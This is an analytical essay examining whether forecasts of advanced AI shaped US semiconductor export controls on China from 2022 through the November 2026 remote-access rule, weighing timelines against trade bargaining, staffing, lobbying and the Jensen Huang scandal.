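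In September 2022, a few weeks before the chip export controls, Jake Sullivan said that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. That aim doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives.

### From ChatGPT to the diffusion rule

Expectations had changed a great deal by the time the bureau updated the controls in October 2023. Brookings writes that ChatGPT made superintelligence seem only a few years off, and that this thinking led to the 2023 update and later to the diffusion rule. A lawyers' summary, Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), describes American leadership in AI as the bureau's primary concern.

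The same summary gives a simpler explanation for most of the changes. Lawyers had expected amendments since the first version. During the year, the bureau had seen Chinese companies obtain restricted goods through other countries, so it required licences for more destinations. It also extended the controls to less powerful chips, after Nvidia had designed models such as the H800 to fit just inside the old limits. A government that still expected AGI in 2060 would have had good reason to make these changes. ChatGPT may have affected how urgently officials made them and how they described them.

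The update is also weak evidence that anyone changed their view on the controls. The officials who grew more worried about AGI after ChatGPT had already created the controls, so their new forecasts may only have strengthened their existing view.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added limits on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly. The rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). Someone with a short timeline would care mainly about delaying Chinese AI, since setting back China's chip industry matters more over a decade or two.

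The diffusion rule, issued on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, is the strongest evidence up to that point that forecasts influenced export policy. It required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and trustworthy buyers. It also restricted exports of *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, for closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Mondaq's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion Of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that this threshold was meant for the next generation of models. Officials writing a rule for unreleased models must have some forecast in mind, even if only that those models will be dangerous.

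Specialists discussing the rule that week also gave reasons that had little to do with AGI. On ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, whose subtitle was about whether Biden could "secure the AGI", Dylan Patel talked more about data centres. What he described would have alarmed anyone who wanted the existing controls to work. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was renting large numbers of chips from American cloud companies. Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and much of it served Chinese firms.

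### DeepSeek and the reversals of 2025

DeepSeek's R1 came out a week after the diffusion rule, and Nvidia soon lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. If AI news moves policy views in a predictable direction, these events should have moved many.

Views moved in different directions, or not at all. Amodei argued that the controls now mattered more than ever. Ben Thompson became more doubtful that the United States could cut China off. Jensen Huang called the controls a "failure" in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent while Chinese companies gained energy and government support (Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*). In the same remarks, he estimated that DeepSeek had increased the computing people need by "maybe 100 to 1000 times". If he is right, a chip shortage would hurt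 China much more than before, which is a reason to keep the controls.

DeepSeek's success was mainly evidence about how far behind China was, and less about when transformative AI would arrive. A person could shorten her estimate of China's catch-up time without changing her AI timeline. In the break-even formula, that lowers *p*, the probability that AI arrives before China catches up, and weakens the case for controls. DeepSeek's success also now looks like weaker evidence that China had drawn level. Almost two years later, 80,000 Hours puts Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones.

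The Trump administration first responded by tightening controls, restricting sales of the H20. In May it dropped the diffusion rule to address complaints from countries that feared being shut out of AI, and in July it approved H20 sales. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) linked the softer approach to a search for leverage in trade talks and a wish to spread American AI abroad. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican who opposed the H20 sales, thought some chief executives had talked the president into allowing them.

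These dates fit poorly with the theory that fading hopes of AGI loosened the controls. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan made their best-known arguments against imminent AGI in August 2025, after GPT-5 disappointed many people. The administration had already dropped the diffusion rule and the H20 restrictions by then. White House officials may have had private doubts earlier, but the public evidence that AGI was further off came after both decisions.

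Staffing is another explanation. By September 2025 the administration had gutted the National Security Council, which had previously driven export control policy, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Specialists were leaving the Commerce Department, and trade negotiations had taken priority over controls. One former official compared the situation to building a nonproliferation regime without physicists. Under Biden, the people who believed in scaling had worked on the council. If they left and nobody with similar views replaced them, policy could loosen without anyone revising a forecast.

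The Affiliates Rule is the clearest case of bargaining changing policy. From September 29, 2025, it applied blacklist restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The government suspended it for a year on November 10, after trade talks with China, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) reports. Trade negotiations easily explain both decisions, and no AI development during those six weeks does.

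Trump then decided in December to license the H200, a decision Sullivan called "nuts". That week, Miller (2025) described a year of intense disagreement between officials who wanted tighter limits for national security and others who wanted American chipmakers to keep their market share. Huang's lobbying helped the second group win, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

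Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US on planned chip sale guardrails* (2026) reports that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, which collected comments on them from Alibaba and ByteDance. A government would be unlikely to consult Chinese companies on the terms if it thought the next two years would decide the AI race. It might do so if it thought AI was far off, or if it simply wanted the sales to go ahead.

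### A view with a condition attached

On February 26, 2026, Brookings published the most explicit forecast-based argument for looser controls. It started from a question in Sullivan and Feldman's framework, whether superintelligence was imminent. If it was, and only American chips could produce it, delaying China for a few years might have given the United States a permanent advantage. But according to the article, scaling "seems to have hit a wall", the leading models were becoming hard to tell apart, and future progress would come from useful applications. On that premise, strict controls would mainly push American suppliers out of the world's biggest chip market, so licensing the H200 was the right direction.

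The premise of a plateau did not last long. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how well a model could find flaws in widely used software. By June, Anthropic was describing Mythos as a step closer to recursive self-improvement (Chow 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). On November 5, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their rate before October 2025, though even an unchanged rate would have contradicted a plateau. METR attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI (Croucher 2026, *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*).

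Brookings had given other reasons, so its conclusion could still hold even though this premise failed. One was that controls didn't work very well, since the Chinese company Zhipu had built GLM-5, a model with good coding skills, entirely on Chinese chips. That reason has weakened too, though less decisively. After the United States restricted rented compute in November, Tencent's president admitted that the company's model training would slow down and updates would come later, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Chinese chips could evidently support some good models, but they couldn't replace what Tencent had been using.

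The remaining reason, the loss of the Chinese market, doesn't depend on whether AI has reached a plateau. But it justifies selling chips only if the loss is larger than the expected benefit of a lead. Someone who was sure of a plateau in February could ignore that benefit, but by November she would have had to estimate it.

*Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (Brookings, September 2026) discusses the dangers of advanced models, but different Brookings experts wrote the February commentary, so comparing the two doesn't show whether anyone kept or revised their argument.

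A columnist in Hindustan Times defended the same policy without sharing the premise. Writing after the November rule, the columnist accepted that an economic and technological "blastoff" may already be happening and expected AI to put both the American and Chinese systems under stress, but still preferred cultivating long-term leadership to exploiting a fleeting advantage. The columnist thought letting Chinese developers rent chips abroad had been a sensible trade-off, because it drew business away from China's own chip factories and might have let the United States watch what the developers were doing. The columnist seems to have a fairly short timeline but doubts that it should decide export policy.

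### What officials feared before the scandal

Some views inside the administration moved during 2026. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reported in September that officials had grown concerned over the previous six months about how far AI had come. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could cause havoc in the banking system. He told Congress that his department had been working on safety "nonstop since the release of Mythos", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

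Officials responded to this concern mostly by trying to regulate American models. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, supported an order in May that would have put models through a long government review. Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap it, and Trump later signed a weaker version. An official frightened by a model can regulate its developer, deny chips to a rival, or do both, so the shock didn't necessarily lead to support for chip controls.

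Bessent connected AI to chips that September. In Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he calls it "very important" to keep advanced chips from other countries and says it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have the technology. Huang's scandal came weeks later, so it can't explain these remarks.

These remarks don't sound much like a short timeline, though. Bessent gave no date, and in a later interview with Axios he called warnings about existential risk exaggerated and unhelpful. He also said that the United States couldn't let China overtake it. He had been alarmed by a model that already existed. An existing capability can change someone's view of what chips are good for without changing when they expect AGI, if they have a date in mind at all.

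### The November rule

The largest tightening of export controls in Trump's second term came during a scandal. On October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported on a connection between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang (no relation), an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. American authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, and US intelligence suspected Alice Huang of working for Beijing. China denies this, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On November 8 Jensen Huang told staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and he resigned on November 12.

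On November 16 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, released its rule on remote access. The bureau said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. The law firm WilmerHale reads this as a sign of a split inside the government. The bureau had earlier asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, but it released the rule without one.

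The rule closed a gap left by earlier decisions. In October 2023 the bureau banned exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not make clear whether renting out the chips counted. The diffusion rule would have limited rentals, but the administration dropped it. In November 2026 the bureau took the position that the 2023 rule had banned such rentals all along, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes, so officially part of this policy hardly changed.

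The Institute for Progress estimated that remote access supplied about 24 percent of China's AI compute, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Miller told Mint that even half-hearted enforcement would make the rule "a pretty big shift".

On November 23 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other entities in Southeast Asia. The same day, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026) reports that Trump welcomed his return, saying the government had no evidence that he had acted unlawfully and no reason to see a security risk.

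### Scandal, bargaining, the election and timelines

The scandal best explains the timing of the rule. Bessent had wanted such a rule for months, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured a less restrictive approach. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that both Trump's courtship of President Xi and resistance from advisers sceptical of commercial warfare had slowed the process. Then, within two weeks, Huang was out of office and Lutnick had to explain why his department had not acted against Megaspeed, which left the opponents of tighter controls in a poor position to resist them.

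It explains the rule's content much less well. National Law Review describes a 132-page document, and officials could hardly have written all of it in the four days after Huang resigned. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash* reports that White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Lutnick about Megaspeed since autumn 2025. That was before both Mythos and the scandal, so their position on Megaspeed can't have come from either. Bessent said the departments of State and Defense had also wanted restrictions on the company for months, according to the Associated Press.

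Bargaining with Beijing explains the delay. Lutnick reportedly resisted blacklisting Megaspeed because it could raise trade tensions. But the rule came out just before Trump left for Asia and took effect on November 19, the day of his meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. A government that cared mainly about a pleasant summit would have waited one more week. The administration may have wanted something to trade, although officials insisted that the controls were not up for negotiation.

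Trump summarized the dispute to reporters that Monday entirely in terms of diplomacy. He said one view was that "you don't want to insult China", the other was to go ahead and do what was necessary, and neither was right or wrong. He had told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, but superintelligence is his preferred term for AI in general, so we can infer little from the remark about his AI timelines.

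The election probably mattered least. Rhodium Group reports that the Democrats' victory on November 3 was widely seen as a rebuke to Trump, and that Democratic leaders blamed corruption and an overly powerful technology lobby. This may have made the White House warier of seeming too close to Nvidia. But the new Congress would not meet until January, and the most immediate pressure came from three Republican committee chairs, including Brian Mast, who had asked Huang to attend a closed briefing.

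Shorter timelines fit some features of the rule. Limits on remote access work within months, as someone expecting recursive self-improvement in 2027 would want. The exemption for recommendation systems suggests that officials were targeting advanced AI rather than Chinese technology companies in general. Rhodium Group treats recursive self-improvement as central to the whole debate. The day after Huang resigned, Croucher argued that every chip that reaches China is worth more once AI starts to do AI research, because automated researchers run on chips.

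The H200 policy is the main evidence against a large role for timelines. The administration closed the rental route because Chinese companies were using it to train models, but it still allowed H200 sales directly to them. A president who had concluded that the next year or two would be decisive should have stopped both. Beijing was already keeping most H200s out, so withdrawing the licences would have gained little, and it would have annoyed Xi. But Beijing could let the chips in whenever it chose, including those already waiting in Hong Kong.

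The Biden administration had also tried to restrict the same rentals in January 2025, well before the evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, so the forecasts of late 2026 weren't necessary for a rule like this. Fast progress probably made the subject a higher priority for officials and gave supporters a better argument. The scandal then removed the obstacles. If Huang's private life had not become public, the rule might well have stalled at the Commerce Department over the winter, even if everyone involved had expected powerful AI soon.

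Public debate followed a similar course. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) treats whether to sell chips to China and whether recursive self-improvement will come in 2027 as separate debates. Lee and Thompson credit the Huang affair with opening up the argument about chips.

### Who changed their mind

Policy tightened in November, but there was little sign that opponents of the change had been persuaded. Lutnick lost the argument. According to Rhodium Group, Sacks suggested that Huang's support for open-source AI had contributed to Huang's removal, and called the removal a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies. Huang had been making much the same case against controls since at least May 2025. Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had wanted a tougher approach before the scandal gave them the chance to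 pursue it.

Bessent is the most likely exception. His department worked much more intensely on AI after Mythos, and he then fought hard for the rule. But we would need to know what he thought of the H200 decision in December 2025 to show that Mythos changed his view of chip exports. If he already opposed that decision, Mythos only made him more determined.

Amodei kept roughly the same forecast and policy, but his reasons grew to include giving American companies room to slow down. This argument has spread. On a trip to Washington, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, heard from several people that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable pacing its own progress.

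In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people how far ahead of China would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer. People who reason from a timeline should be able to give at least a rough one, because the lead they need depends on how long the dangerous period will last and how much safety work they want to do during it. Qian thinks the answer depends less on measured capabilities than on anxiety about China, which makes people seize on any sign that it is catching up. Amodei says the lead should be "as large as possible", which is almost word for word what Sullivan asked for in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released.
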